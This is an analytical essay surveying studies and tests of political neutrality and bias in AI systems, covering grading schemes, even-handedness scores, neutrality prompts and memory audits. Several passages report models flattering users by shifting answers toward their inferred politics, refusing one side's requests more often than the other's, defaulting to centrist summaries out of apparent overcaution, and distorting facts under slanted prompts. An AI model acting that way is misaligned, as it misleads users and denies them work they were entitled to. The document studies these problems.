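In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) define political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and argue that no AI system can fully achieve it. They give several reasons, some stronger than others.

They start from the claim that any response on a political topic takes some kind of position. Even the ideal of neutrality rests on values such as tolerance and civility, so it favours views compatible with those values. That seems right, but it matters little for rent control, since tenants and landlords can both accept a civil summary.

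The political spectrum has no neutral point, because moderate views are political positions too. A system that recommends a mild rent cap as a sensible compromise has taken sides against people who want a strict cap and people who want none. This is a good objection to recommending a compromise, but it has less force against a system that recommends nothing.

Fisher and colleagues reply that doing nothing isn't neutral either, because inaction favours whichever side is already stronger. If a chatbot won't discuss rent control, for example, the current law stays as it is. This argument depends on defining neutrality by its consequences. One unanswered question has almost no effect on housing law, but the same policy in a product with hundreds of millions of users could have a much larger one.

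They also argue that nobody can fully evaluate neutrality, because the consequences of an answer are uncertain and an outsider can't know the intent behind it. But a grader can still examine the output, for example by comparing an essay for rent control with an essay against it, without knowing how either will affect readers or why the model wrote it that way.

The remaining reasons are technical. Training data and the people who rate a model's answers can be politically biased, sometimes by design. Outputs also vary by chance, so a model that is neutral on average can still give a biased answer. These are good reasons to expect some biased answers, but a test can estimate how often they occur.

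Fisher and colleagues doubt that full neutrality would be desirable. Neutrality respects people's freedom to decide for themselves, and reasonable people disagree. But many users prefer a model that shares their views, a list of every viewpoint can overwhelm the reader, and sources on different sides may differ in quality, so treating them equally can mean repeating misinformation.

They then draw on the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". This lets them accept that complete neutrality is unattainable and still ask developers to get closer to it. There is some tension with the earlier premise, because if the spectrum has no neutral point, it isn't obvious what a system would be getting closer to. Raz's idea works better along a single named dimension, such as the share of words each side gets, where an even split is a definite target. Fisher and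 colleagues propose eight approximations, mostly of this narrower kind, and rate each one on utility, safety, clarity, fairness and user agency.

| Level | Approximation | What happens | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | Refusal | The system declines | Utility, user agency |
| One answer | Avoidance | It says something related without answering | Clarity, user agency |
| One answer | Reasonable pluralism | It presents all reasonable viewpoints | Safety, clarity |
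| One answer | Output transparency | It gives a biased answer and labels the bias | Safety, fairness |
| One system | Uniform neutrality | Its answer stays about the same when the metadata changes | User agency |
| One system | Reflective neutrality | Each user gets a system that shares their leaning | Safety, fairness |
| One system | System transparency | The system comes with a description of its bias | Safety, fairness |
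| All systems | Neutrality through diversity | Different systems give varied answers | Safety, clarity |

Few people who type "stay neutral" mean reflective neutrality. Refusing to answer is closer to the ordinary meaning, but a system that refuses only one side's requests is biased overall, even though each refusal looks neutral by itself.

Even if full neutrality is impossible, an approximation can be specified and tested. Fisher and colleagues write uniform neutrality as M(x|K) ≈ M(x|L), meaning that system M answers request x in about the same way given either of two sets of metadata, K and L. Once someone has chosen K and L and decided how close the answers must be, a verifier can return 1 or 0 for pass or fail. A user can also specify an approximation in words, such as "Give the three strongest arguments on each side, in terms its supporters would accept, and don't say who is right."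 A grader can check that instruction much more consistently than "be neutral".

Fisher and colleagues would probably agree, since they propose the approximations for this purpose. The part of their argument that still holds is that choosing an approximation is partly political. Someone has to decide which viewpoints count as reasonable, a word the philosopher John Rawls deliberately left vague. People whose views are left out won't think the result is neutral.

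### Sorting the request before judging the answer

The six meanings conflict on some ordinary requests. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) tried to resolve these conflicts by interviewing experts on how they judge AI answers about the news. The experts came from intelligence analysis, foreign policy, journalism, law, economics and universities. Fisher is one of the five co-authors, and the procedure ends in a verdict of "approximate neutrality", which fits her earlier argument.

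A grader follows a flowchart, first sorting the request by type: a purely factual question, a directed prompt that asks the model to argue a position, a loaded prompt with a false premise or insulting framing, a "should" question, or an open-ended question. Each type has named rules, with examples of answers that pass and fail. The grader applies the rules to decide whether the answer is approximately neutral. If it isn't, the grader uses a second flowchart to classify its lean as left, right or neither, in US terms.

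If a user asks for a speech in favour of rent control for a tenants' meeting, a good speech fails the both-sides test completely but passes under the expert rules, which count faithfully carrying out a directed request as neutral. A refusal to argue the requested side fails under those rules, although it states no opinion and refusal is the first approximation of neutrality on Fisher and colleagues' list. Passing the speech is sensible if the system would write the landlords' speech just as willingly. But the grader is given only one request and one answer, and detecting a system that writes better speeches for tenants requires comparing its speeches for both sides.

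The both-sides test errs in the other direction on settled empirical questions. The evidence that human activity is warming the climate is overwhelming, so an answer that gave equal space to each side of the political disagreement would mislead the reader. The expert rules count false equivalence between strong and weak claims as a failure. They also require an answer that calls an issue "nuanced" to then describe something complex, because the word can disguise a one-sided answer. In the rent-control debate, some claims about supply may be well supported and others not, so a grader would have to classify the claims as well as the request.

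The question "Why are greedy landlords fighting rent control?" assumes that landlords are greedy. A model that only lists the reasons accepts that premise, while one that spends three paragraphs defending landlords changes the subject and may look partisan. Goldfarb and colleagues want the model to correct the premise without overcorrecting. This is a reasonable standard, but graders could easily disagree about how much correction is enough.

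Goldfarb and colleagues tested whether the rules are clear enough to use by having two experts independently label about 160 answers. The experts' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), was 0.72, above the team's minimum of 0.67. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.60 to 0.83, so the true figure could be below the minimum. The experts agreed less about which way a biased answer leaned, with an alpha of 0.65.

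An LLM judge built to follow the rules then labelled the same answers. Its F1 score against the experts' final labels, which combines false alarms and misses into one number with a maximum of 1, was 0.86 for neutrality and 0.79 for lean. These are decent results for concepts that are so hard to define. Agreement shows that people can apply the rules consistently, but the rules themselves could still be wrong, and Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that an equally qualified panel might have set different ones. They also report that their expert-guided judge beat judges whose rules came from an AI agent, but they tested this only for source quality, so it isn't evidence about neutrality.

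All five authors are affiliated with Forum AI, which built the evaluation. They argue that AI companies can't credibly grade their own products and that independent evaluators are needed. Forum AI stands to gain if people accept this argument, though it may well be correct. Their scheme for classifying test prompts allows for "customer- or product-specific tasks", which suggests that Forum AI does evaluations as a business. The paper has no statement of competing interests. Forum AI also keeps its test prompts private so that developers can't train for them, which means outsiders can't rerun the test.

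### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic's test measures whether an AI system helps both political sides equally. It pairs requests on the same topic from opposing political positions and compares the responses. eWeek's *Anthropic* gives the example of one request to argue that the Affordable Care Act, a US health law, strengthens healthcare and another to argue that it weakens healthcare.

The version that Anthropic published in November 2025 has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. It covers nine types of task, including persuasive essays, stories, jokes, evaluations of evidence and questions about the model's opinion. The model answers each request separately. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then grades the answers on three measures:

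- *Even-handedness* is whether both answers are helpful, with similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score low.
- *Opposing perspectives* is whether an answer acknowledges the other side, for example with a caveat or a "however".
- *Refusals* are answers in which the model declines to help.

The final scores are averages over all pairs, with every topic weighted equally.

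Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% on even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. Anthropic treats the top four as similar. Opus 4.1 scored highest on opposing perspectives, at 46%, followed by Sonnet 4.5 at 35%, Grok 4 at 34% and Llama 4 at 31%. Refusal rates ranged from almost zero for Grok 4 to 9% for Llama 4.

Grok 4 and Llama 4 were three points apart on opposing perspectives but 30 points apart on even-handedness, so adding caveats is different from helping both sides equally. Caveats also aren't always desirable. A speech for tenants that included a paragraph arguing the landlords' side would do better on opposing perspectives but worse under the expert rules for directed requests. A single "neutrality score" combining the three measures would be hard to interpret.

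Anthropic didn't test all six models under the same conditions. It tested the Claude models with the Claude.ai system prompt, which tells Claude to be even-handed, and tested GPT-5 and Gemini without any system prompt. Anthropic notes that system prompts can noticeably affect the results. An operator who builds on Claude through Anthropic's API writes a separate system prompt and isn't bound by the Claude.ai standards, so the 95% figure may not apply to that operator's product.

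Anthropic also checked the grader. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 gave the same verdict on even-handedness 92% of the time, and Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 did so 94% of the time. Human graders in a similar comparison agreed 85% of the time. The raw figures support Anthropic's conclusion that models are more consistent than people, but most pairs pass, so graders would often agree by chance. If each grader passes 90% of pairs, two graders would agree on 82% by chance, and 92% agreement would give a Cohen's kappa of about 0.56, which is moderate and close to what Xu and colleagues found for judges of tone and persona. By the same calculation, the human graders agreed only slightly more often than chance, though their sample may have had a different mix of passes and failures.

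Claude and GPT-5 disagreed as graders partly over what even-handedness means. An appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check on 250 prompts in which they differed most on Llama 4's answers. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer politely noted that the issue was complex but never did the task, and it passed some pairs in which both answers were helpful but one was better argued. Claude failed these pairs. Both graders had the same written criteria, but GPT-5 gave more weight to tone and Claude gave more to substance. Claude's reading seems better for someone who wants equal help.

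Anthropic also notes that the test focuses mainly on current US politics, covers only single replies to short prompts, and doesn't give more weight to the topics voters care about most. Different measures of bias might give quite different results.

### The scores in 2026

In April, Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reported scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. With 1,350 pairs, chance alone can move a score of 95% by about a point in either direction, so these scores are practically the same as the 2025 results. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reported that the model performed much like earlier models on bias and integrity. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 described the model as slightly more even-handed on political prompts than Claude Opus 5.

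The latest figure is 99% for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, from Anthropic's midterms post of 14 October, as reported in The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). On the original 1,350 pairs, this would mean about 14 failed pairs instead of about 68, too large an improvement to be chance. But The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run news site, did not find the number of pairs, the grader or the margin of error for the new result on the Anthropic pages it checked. If the grader changed, the 99% might not be comparable with the earlier 95%. The prompts have also been public since 2025 and, as with IFEval, a score near the maximum on a public test is weaker evidence of how a model handles requests outside the test.

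The site ran its own test on 36 mirror-image pairs. Two judges from outside Anthropic found Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 even-handed on 34 to 36 of them. The margins of error ran from 82% to 100%, so the results are consistent with 99% but also with 95%. When the site repeated single requests, GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, declined to write an email to a neighbour for the Republican side in 7 of 10 attempts and for the Democratic side in 1 of 10. One pair on one website can't support a conclusion about the model in general, but it does show that a single attempt at each request could easily have missed or exaggerated the difference.

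OpenAI reported in October 2025 that GPT-5 showed less political bias on its own test than any previous OpenAI model, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025). A month later, GPT-5 came fifth of six on Anthropic's test. The two results don't conflict, because OpenAI compared GPT-5 with its older models and Anthropic compared it with competitors. But each company wrote the definition, ran the test and published the score for its own products. Anthropic has at least released its prompts and grading instructions, and it said in April that three outside organizations were helping it review more broadly how its models handle free expression, including political conversations.

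### Requests without a mirror image

The rent-control request, "Summarise the arguments, neutrally", has no opposite to pair it with, so a paired-prompts score doesn't directly show whether the summary is balanced. This matters because information requests seem to be much more common than requests for partisan essays or voting advice. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week. About 5.75% of US conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and only about 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for.

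Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that the political share had risen to about 10% by Election Day, and that most people with election questions still wanted information. They were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote in less prominent contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures. There may be little published material on either side of those contests, so a balanced answer is probably harder to write.

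A grader needs a standard of balance to judge a single text. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) bases its standard on Wikipedia's neutral point of view rule. The definition has eight clauses, including fair and proportional coverage of all significant viewpoints, no taking sides, and no judgemental language, so it combines at least three of the meanings in the table above. Four models used it to rate articles about 1,394 politicians in Wikipedia and in Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by the AI model Grok. Each model rated every article on a five-point scale from "strongly biased against" to "strongly biased in favor".

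DeepSeek's model rated 86.9% of the articles neutral and Claude rated 25% neutral, so the share of neutral articles depends mostly on the judge. Yet all four judges found more bias in Grokipedia than in Wikipedia, though Grok found the smallest difference. As with the judges of tone and persona, they agreed on how the systems compared but not on the absolute level of neutrality.

The definition of neutrality made little difference to the ratings. When Vlahos and colleagues removed it from the prompt and had the judges rate 200 of the articles again, 86.25% of the ratings stayed the same. They take this as a sign that the Wikipedia-style wording hadn't favoured Wikipedia. It could also mean that the judges were largely applying the idea of neutrality they already had. An operator who writes a definition for an LLM judge should test whether changing it affects the ratings.

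### Why political quizzes measure something else

Many studies of political bias have given models a quiz, most often the Political Compass Test, which asks how strongly a person agrees with a list of statements and places them on an economic and a social scale. *Only a Little to the Left* (Faulborn, Sen and colleagues, 2025) explains why the results can mislead: there is little documentation of how the quiz was developed or tested, some statements are loaded, and others are irrelevant, such as one about whether astrology explains many things.

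The framing of a statement can determine whether a model's answer counts as left-wing or right-wing. GPT-3.5 agreed with a statement from the Political Compass Test that people who refuse available work shouldn't expect society's support, which counts as a right-wing answer. It also agreed with a statement from the World Values Survey, a long-running academic study of attitudes, that government should do more to ensure that everyone is provided for, which counts as a left-wing answer.

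Forcing a model to choose from fixed answers is also a problem. Users rarely ask a model to rate its agreement from 1 to 5, and when Faulborn and colleagues did, the results differed considerably from those for free-text answers, in no consistent direction. Their own test used 89 statements from both sources. Each statement had three versions, including a reworded one and a political opposite, and each version was asked in ten ways. Eleven models answered every combination three times, giving 88,110 responses. A trained classifier then labelled each response as agreeing, disagreeing or neutral.

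For each political side d, the bias is the share of answers that agree with that side's statements minus the share that disagree. The total is

(Bias_right − Bias_left) / 2,

which runs from −1 (left) to 1 (right). Suppose a model agrees with 70% of left-wing statements and disagrees with 20%, and agrees with 30% of right-wing statements and disagrees with 60%. Its biases are 0.5 and −0.3, and its total is −0.4.

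None of the eleven models came out clearly on the right. Models trained to follow instructions leaned further left than the versions that had only been pretrained, and GPT-4 was close to the centre. The Political Compass Test exaggerated the lean of several models, especially GPT-3.5. How the question was asked affected the pretrained models most. One small Llama 2 model leaned moderately left when asked for its opinion and strongly right when asked to "please respond". The models are several generations old, so their positions are weak evidence about current systems, but the problems with the method don't depend on the model.

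This is a better test than the quiz, but it still measures which statements a model endorses. A model could get a total of 0 by staying neutral on every statement or by agreeing with all of them, left and right. Faulborn and colleagues accept this because a model that argues for both sides has no consistent ideology. A user who wanted the model to give no opinion would be satisfied only if it stayed neutral on every statement.

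A model's lean on a political quiz also doesn't show whether it would write equally good speeches for tenants and landlords, or which arguments it would leave out of a 200-word summary. Current models may not answer the quiz at all. On yes-or-no political questions from The Stochastic Parrot, Haiku 5.5 declined in 7 of 24 responses and Sonnet 5.5 in 6. Researchers using a forced-choice quiz have to discard those responses or press the model until it picks a side, although declining is what some users mean by neutrality.

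## What changes when a model is asked to be neutral

A *neutrality instruction* is a request from a user or operator that the model answer without favouring a political side. The published even-handedness scores don't show the effect of this instruction, because each score comes from a single set of conditions. Claude's score of 95%, for example, comes from runs in which the system prompt always asked for even-handedness.

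The few studies that compare answers with and without an instruction to be neutral suggest that the instruction makes answers seem more balanced to readers but sometimes makes their content worse. Other parts of a prompt can also slant an answer, including some that don't mention politics.

### What readers noticed

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall made this comparison in 2025 with ordinary readers as judges. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), they collected 180,126 evaluations from 10,007 Americans, covering 24 models and 30 political topics. Respondents compared pairs of answers and judged their partisan slant without knowing which models had written them.

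When models were not asked to be neutral, respondents saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions (Harrison, 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*). Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats did, but Democrats also saw one in models from seven of the eight companies.

The researchers then added a short request for neutrality to the models' standing instructions. Respondents saw less slant in the new answers and rated them as better. The lab describes the reduction as significant and says it was largest among Republicans, who had seen more slant to begin with. Republicans also became modestly more interested in using the models.

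The instruction seems to have worked partly by making the answers more ambivalent. The neutral versions used words such as "balance", "careful", "complex" and "sides" more often. Those words can introduce a real account of both positions, but a model can also add them without changing its arguments. The expert rules of Goldfarb and colleagues guard against this, but a survey respondent might well accept such an answer as neutral.

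Harrison presents two answers on the death penalty that differ in content as well as tone. A model from Alibaba argued for abolition without mentioning victims' families or deterrence. A Google model asked to be neutral gave strong arguments on both sides and noted that there was "no widespread consensus". But these are two separate models, and respondents already saw Google's as the least slanted, so we can't attribute the difference to the instruction alone.

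Perceived slant is also different from error, since, as Hall acknowledges, readers may see a correct answer as biased and a wrong one as neutral. Most of the 30 topics concern values rather than facts, so the study doesn't show how the instruction affects responses to questions with a clear answer. In his later essay *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall describes a February 2024 case in which a user asked Google's Gemini whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had harmed society more, and Gemini left it to each individual to decide. Telling a model to be neutral could plausibly produce more answers like that.

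The essay also reports that in a later round of the survey, with models released by late summer 2025, Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers that respondents had judged unslanted. An operator therefore has little reason to fear that neutral answers will put off one party's voters. Hall adds that language models' ratings of political bias often differ from the public's. This is a problem for most of the other research on neutrality instructions, which relies almost entirely on programs and LLM judges for grading.

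### Four prompts for fairer news summaries

In *When Bigger Isn't Better*, Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026) tested longer instructions on a task closer to the rent-control summary. Each input was a set of complete news articles about one event, taken from left-wing, centrist and right-wing outlets. The baseline prompt asked only for a comprehensive summary.

Four other prompts asked for fairness. One explained how to do the task fairly, and another gave the model the persona of a fair summariser. A third, structured prompt listed steps, such as identifying the different stakeholders and leaving out personal opinions. The fourth stated each publisher's political leaning and asked for a neutral tone with proportional representation. The team tried all four on mid-sized models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, and programs scored the summaries on five measures.

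| Measure | What it captures | Effect of the four prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Neutralisation | Share of sentences with a neutral tone | Large, but varied by model and prompt |
| Equal fairness | Gap between the most and least represented political leanings | Large, but varied by model and prompt |
| Ratio fairness | Match between the summary's mix of leanings and the sources' | Large, but varied by model and prompt |
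| Entity coverage | Share of the people, places and organisations in the sources that the summary names | Fell below the baseline in all three families |
| Entity sentiment | Match between the summary's tone towards the main entities and the sources' tone | Almost none |

The structured prompt gave the steadiest results. Listing the publishers' leanings worked less well, even though it gave the model the most information.

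The fall in entity coverage is a side effect that could easily matter to a reader. A summary of the rent-control debate might have a more even tone because it no longer names the tenants' union or the landlords' association, and someone checking only for loaded words would record this as an improvement.

Two of the measures, ratio fairness and equal fairness, can also conflict. If six of ten articles come from left-wing outlets, two from centrist ones and two from right-wing ones, ratio fairness requires a 60/20/20 split, while equal fairness requires thirds. A prompt that asks for "fair representation" doesn't specify which one, so some of the variation between models may come from different interpretations of the request.

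Huang and colleagues also had the largest model in each family compare the summaries from every model in that family and pick the fairest. This was no more reliable than the prompts. Gemma 3 got worse on most measures, Llama 3 improved on one, and Qwen 2.5 hardly changed.

### Centrist summaries and faithful ones

A user who asks for a neutral summary of a partisan article might want a fair account of what the author argues, or a text with the partisanship removed. In *Left, Right, or Center?*, Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026) tested both readings. They had nine models summarise 1,000 news articles, evenly divided among left, centre and right, in about 100 tokens each. The models summarised each article under four prompts, which asked for a faithful, centrist, left-leaning or right-leaning version. Gemini 3 Pro then labelled every summary left, centre or right. A faithful summary counted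 as correct if it got the same label as its source.

| Summaries with the intended label | Faithful | Centrist | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.6% | 97.4% | 84.5% | 61.3% |
| GPT-5 | 43.1% | 93.6% | 88.8% | 60.5% |
| Grok 4 | 44.2% | 92.4% | 95.3% | 83.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 40.9% | 95.2% | 51.9% | 32.4% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 40.8% | 89.4% | 11.8% | 6.8% |

The centrist prompt has by far the highest compliance rate, but its effect may be small, and for Qwen 3 14B it changed almost nothing. The model's summaries were labelled centre 89.4% of the time when the prompt asked for centrist text, and nearly as often when it asked for a left-wing slant. With the left-wing prompt, 88.2% of the summaries missed the intended label, and Kennedy and colleagues found that misses rarely got the opposite label.

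The scores for faithful summaries fit the same pattern. A model that always wrote centrist text would score about 33%, because a third of the articles were centrist. The nine models scored 38 to 44%, and most of their errors were again summaries labelled centre. GPT-5 and Grok 4 could write partisan text when told to, so their collapse towards the centre was a default rather than a limit on their ability.

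Some of the collapse may come from the judge. When Kennedy and colleagues had the models label 12,000 articles, all the commercial models overused the centre label, and Gemini 3 Pro's agreement with the reference labels was low (Cohen's kappa of 0.21). Huang and colleagues used a different classifier and found almost the opposite. Their baseline summaries gave too little space to centrist views and too much to partisan ones. The models and articles also differed, but it would be unwise to trust either classifier's absolute figures.

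Kennedy and colleagues suggest that safety training makes models overcautious about partisan language. They didn't test this, and the main support is that Grok 4, whose developer says it tries to avoid needless refusals, was the most willing to write with a slant. Whatever the cause, asking only for a neutral summary isn't a good way to find out what a landlords' group argued. The prompt "Summarise the author's argument accurately, and don't add your own view" is less likely to produce a summary that weakens or omits the argument.

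### Where an unsided request lands

Labels such as "centre" and averages near zero can hide very different behaviour. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026), a study of the political stance of models' answers, points out that an average lean of zero could mean either that every answer was balanced or that answers slanted in opposite directions cancelled out. A single answer can also be labelled neutral because it presents both sides, declines to commit or is ambivalent.

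Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026), in *Clash of Languages*, avoid an external definition of the centre by using each model's own writing as the scale. Suppose the topic were rent control. The model would write ten passages in favour, ten against and ten under prompts that name no side, all in the same language. Software turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and fits a formula that separates the passages for from those against. The formula then gives each of the other ten passages a score

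s = 2p − 1,

where p is the estimated probability that the passage belongs with the case for. A passage that looks 70% like the case for would score 0.4, and one exactly between the two sides would score 0. The average over the ten passages, after combining the results from three embedding programs, is the *neutral point* for that model, language and topic.

The team calculated it for 11 models, 16 languages and 14 topics, using about 74,000 passages. The prompts for the neutral passages simply used words such as "about" or "regarding" where the others had "supporting" or "opposing". None of the prompts included an instruction to be neutral. The study also had no run without these neutral-passage prompts for comparison, so it shows how models write when the prompt doesn't specify a side, but it can't show the effect of an instruction to be neutral.

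Most of the variation, 88%, was between passages written by the same model in the same language on the same topic. Of the remaining 12%, which was systematic, language and its interactions accounted for 62%, the topic for 26%, and everything to do with the choice of model for 12%. Language therefore accounted for about 7% of all the variation, and the model for about 1.4%.

No language leaned one way on every topic. Language mattered most for democracy and gender and least for renewable energy, and two languages that differed on one topic could agree or switch positions on another. The models largely shared this pattern, with the average of ten models' results correlating at 0.61 with the eleventh's, so switching models wouldn't remove it. An operator with customers in Greece and Thailand can't assume that the results of an English test apply to them.

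The language effect might come from the particular translations, however. Claude Opus 4.7 translated the short phrases that made up the prompts once for each language, and a second set of translations might have given different results. Amayuelas and colleagues estimated how much this could matter by comparing near-synonyms within a language, such as "about" and "regarding". Swapping one for another moved the neutral point by 0.163, about twice as much as changing the model (0.085) but less than changing the language (0.284). The translations would have to matter a good deal more than synonyms do to explain the whole language effect.

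The team attributes the 88% to the wording of the prompts, because it stayed about the same when they set the randomness to zero. "Wording" here includes the genre each of the ten prompts asked for, such as a news article or an editorial, and the aspect of the topic, such as cost or privacy. Prompts that several models shared explained at most 45% of this variation. Some of the rest probably comes from the scoring, which is unreliable for single passages. Its correlation with human ratings was 0.31 to 0.37 for single passages, compared with 0.64 between two human raters, and 0.51 to 0.77 for averages over whole topics.

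A neutral point of 0 doesn't guarantee a balanced text. If a model writes a timid case for landlords and a passionate one for tenants, the midpoint between them will still favour tenants. The measure is better at showing whether a model's position moves than whether it is fair.

### Word limits and loaded requests

The rent-control request asks for both neutrality and brevity, but brevity can undermine neutrality. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* describes a replication of a 2026 Washington Post test that found that chatbots gave mostly left-wing arguments. The newspaper's system prompt limited answers to 30 words and set a ninth-grade reading level, but didn't mention politics. The replication ran the test with that prompt, with the same prompt minus the word limit, and with no system prompt.

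| Answers giving only left-wing arguments | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Full system prompt | about 80% | 38.0% |
| Without the 30-word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Without any system prompt | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Same, live two-party disputes only | 15.8% | 0% |

The last row leaves out questions where few members of one party hold the position assigned to that party, such as whether the United States should conquer territory for resources. Because this changes the set of questions, only the first three rows show the effect of the prompt.

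A 200-word limit leaves far more room for a second side than a 30-word limit, so the effect should be weaker. Still, an operator who tests neutrality with long answers and then adds "keep it short" should repeat the test. Small phrases may matter too. When the replication removed one sentence at a time, "Do not give the essay a title" seemed to matter more than the reading level instruction, though the difference was within the margin of error. If the difference is real, perhaps the word "essay" suggests arguing for one side.

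Giving both sides also didn't guarantee neutrality. Under a stricter grading, 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers on the live disputes showed at least some preference for the left, although only 21.1% failed to treat right-wing arguments seriously. The figure for Claude Opus 4.8 was 29.5%. The judges were GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, so each helped grade a model from its own company, but they agreed on most verdicts, and GPT-5.6 Sol matched the newspaper's labels on 178 of 180 answers.

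A user can also directly push a model away from neutrality. In *Inference-Time Mitigation of Adversarial Political Bias in Large Language Models*, Panchagnula, Coburn and colleagues (2026) had five small open models write 100-word summaries of 100 transcripts of speeches and debates in the US Congress. Some prompts were neutral. Others were written from a liberal or conservative viewpoint, with phrases such as "systemic oppression" or "traditional American values". An LLM judge rated the neutrality of the summaries from 1 to 5.

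The average score was 4.24 with the neutral prompts and, according to the paper, 2.14 with the slanted ones. The slanted-prompt scores it lists for the five models average only about 1.7, so the 2.14 is uncertain, but the drop is large either way. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, also dropped, from 4.40 to 1.30 with the liberal prompt and 2.00 with the conservative one.

Whether that is a failure depends on what the user wanted. Under the expert rules of Goldfarb and colleagues, a model that argues a position on request has responded correctly. The judge's ratings for factual accuracy are more worrying, because no reading of the request would call for inaccuracy. Llama 3 8B's rating fell from 4.87 to 1.93 with the liberal prompt and to 1.87 with the conservative one, which suggests that the model distorted or invented facts to fit the slant.

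Panchagnula and colleagues then added instructions that required neutrality whatever the user asked for. The model first had to identify the policy under debate and list the arguments for and against it. It then had to plan an opening that dropped the requested slant, and state that it would summarise both sides neutrally. With these instructions, responses to slanted requests averaged about 4.2, almost the same as responses to neutral ones. Ministral 3 14B recovered least, scoring 3.20 compared with 3.85 under neutral prompts.

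This is the clearest evidence that a neutrality instruction can have a large effect. It also fits the results for news summaries, where a list of steps worked more consistently than a general appeal to fairness. The instruction had a lot of room to raise the scores because the slanted prompts had pushed them so low. The same instruction could add very little on an ordinary question that a model already answers in a balanced way.

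### The user's apparent politics

Users often reveal their politics without asking for a slanted answer. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested six models on 500 survey questions, chosen from a larger set because they divided Democrats from Republicans the most. They changed only an opening sentence, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question," and checked whether each model's choice was closer to the answers of real Democrats or Republicans.

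| Who is asking | Questions on which the model was closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| Nobody in particular | 70–77% |
| An AI researcher at a university | Within 5 points of that |
| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| A conservative Republican | 14–43% |

By a finer measure, the conservative sentence moved the answers about eight times as far as the progressive one. The models already agreed with Democrats on most questions, which left less room to move left and could explain part of the difference. Törnberg and Schimmel propose that the models also treated an unidentified asker as someone who wanted left-leaning answers. When they asked the models what the asker wanted to hear, the models named the Democratic option 75% of the time with no identity given, 87% for the progressive and 19% for the conservative. This evidence is suggestive at best because, as Törnberg and Schimmel acknowledge,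 a model's account of its own reasons can be wrong.

They also argue that the models were adapting to a person and weren't just treating "as a conservative Republican" as an instruction to answer like one. Their evidence is that models that initially leaned further left moved further right, with a correlation of 0.80. This is weak evidence because there were only six models, and if they all end up in roughly the same place, the ones that start furthest from it will have moved the most, whatever the reason.

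This result makes it harder to measure the effect of a neutrality instruction by comparing answers with and without it. The prompt without the instruction also implies something about who is asking, and no wording removes that entirely. When Törnberg and Schimmel presented the asker as a student, a retiree or an "ordinary American", the answers changed only slightly. The default answers therefore seem close to what various ordinary users would get, but a conservative user who has mentioned their politics could get very different answers even before asking for neutrality.

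The models had to choose one of the listed options, so they could not give both sides. They also had no system prompt and no instruction to be neutral. The effect was far smaller for open questions asked in real accounts. The Center for Information Technology Policy's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes an audit that Princeton researchers ran in the last days before the US midterms. They recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races and had each one ask the same election questions twice with ChatGPT's memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. Two LLM judges rated the slant of every answer on a seven-point scale.

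Two answers differed more in slant when one was written with memory on than when both were written with it off, but only by 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly a tenth of a point. With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's side. ChatGPT told users how to vote in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The researchers found no substantial difference in tone or sources, so the slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised.

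A tenth of a point is too little for most readers to notice in one answer. Some participants' answers may have shifted more than the average, though, because ChatGPT probably knew a lot about some people's politics and nothing about others'. The comparison could also understate the total effect of personal information, since ChatGPT often has a user's name and rough location even with memory off. The Center for Information Technology Policy calls the results preliminary.

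Neither study tested whether telling a model to "stay neutral" cancels the effect of a user's politics. It would plausibly help, since standing instructions worked against openly slanted requests. But those instructions told the model to remove a slant that was obvious in the request, and a shift in emphasis drawn from old conversations is harder for both the model and the user to spot. Someone who wants to be sure of getting the same answer as everyone else can more simply turn memory off before asking.

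### Partisan structure behind balanced text

Developers train many models to sound balanced on political topics by default. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) examined what this training changes inside a model by comparing two versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The base version had only been pretrained, while Meta had trained the Instruct version further to follow instructions and behave as an assistant.

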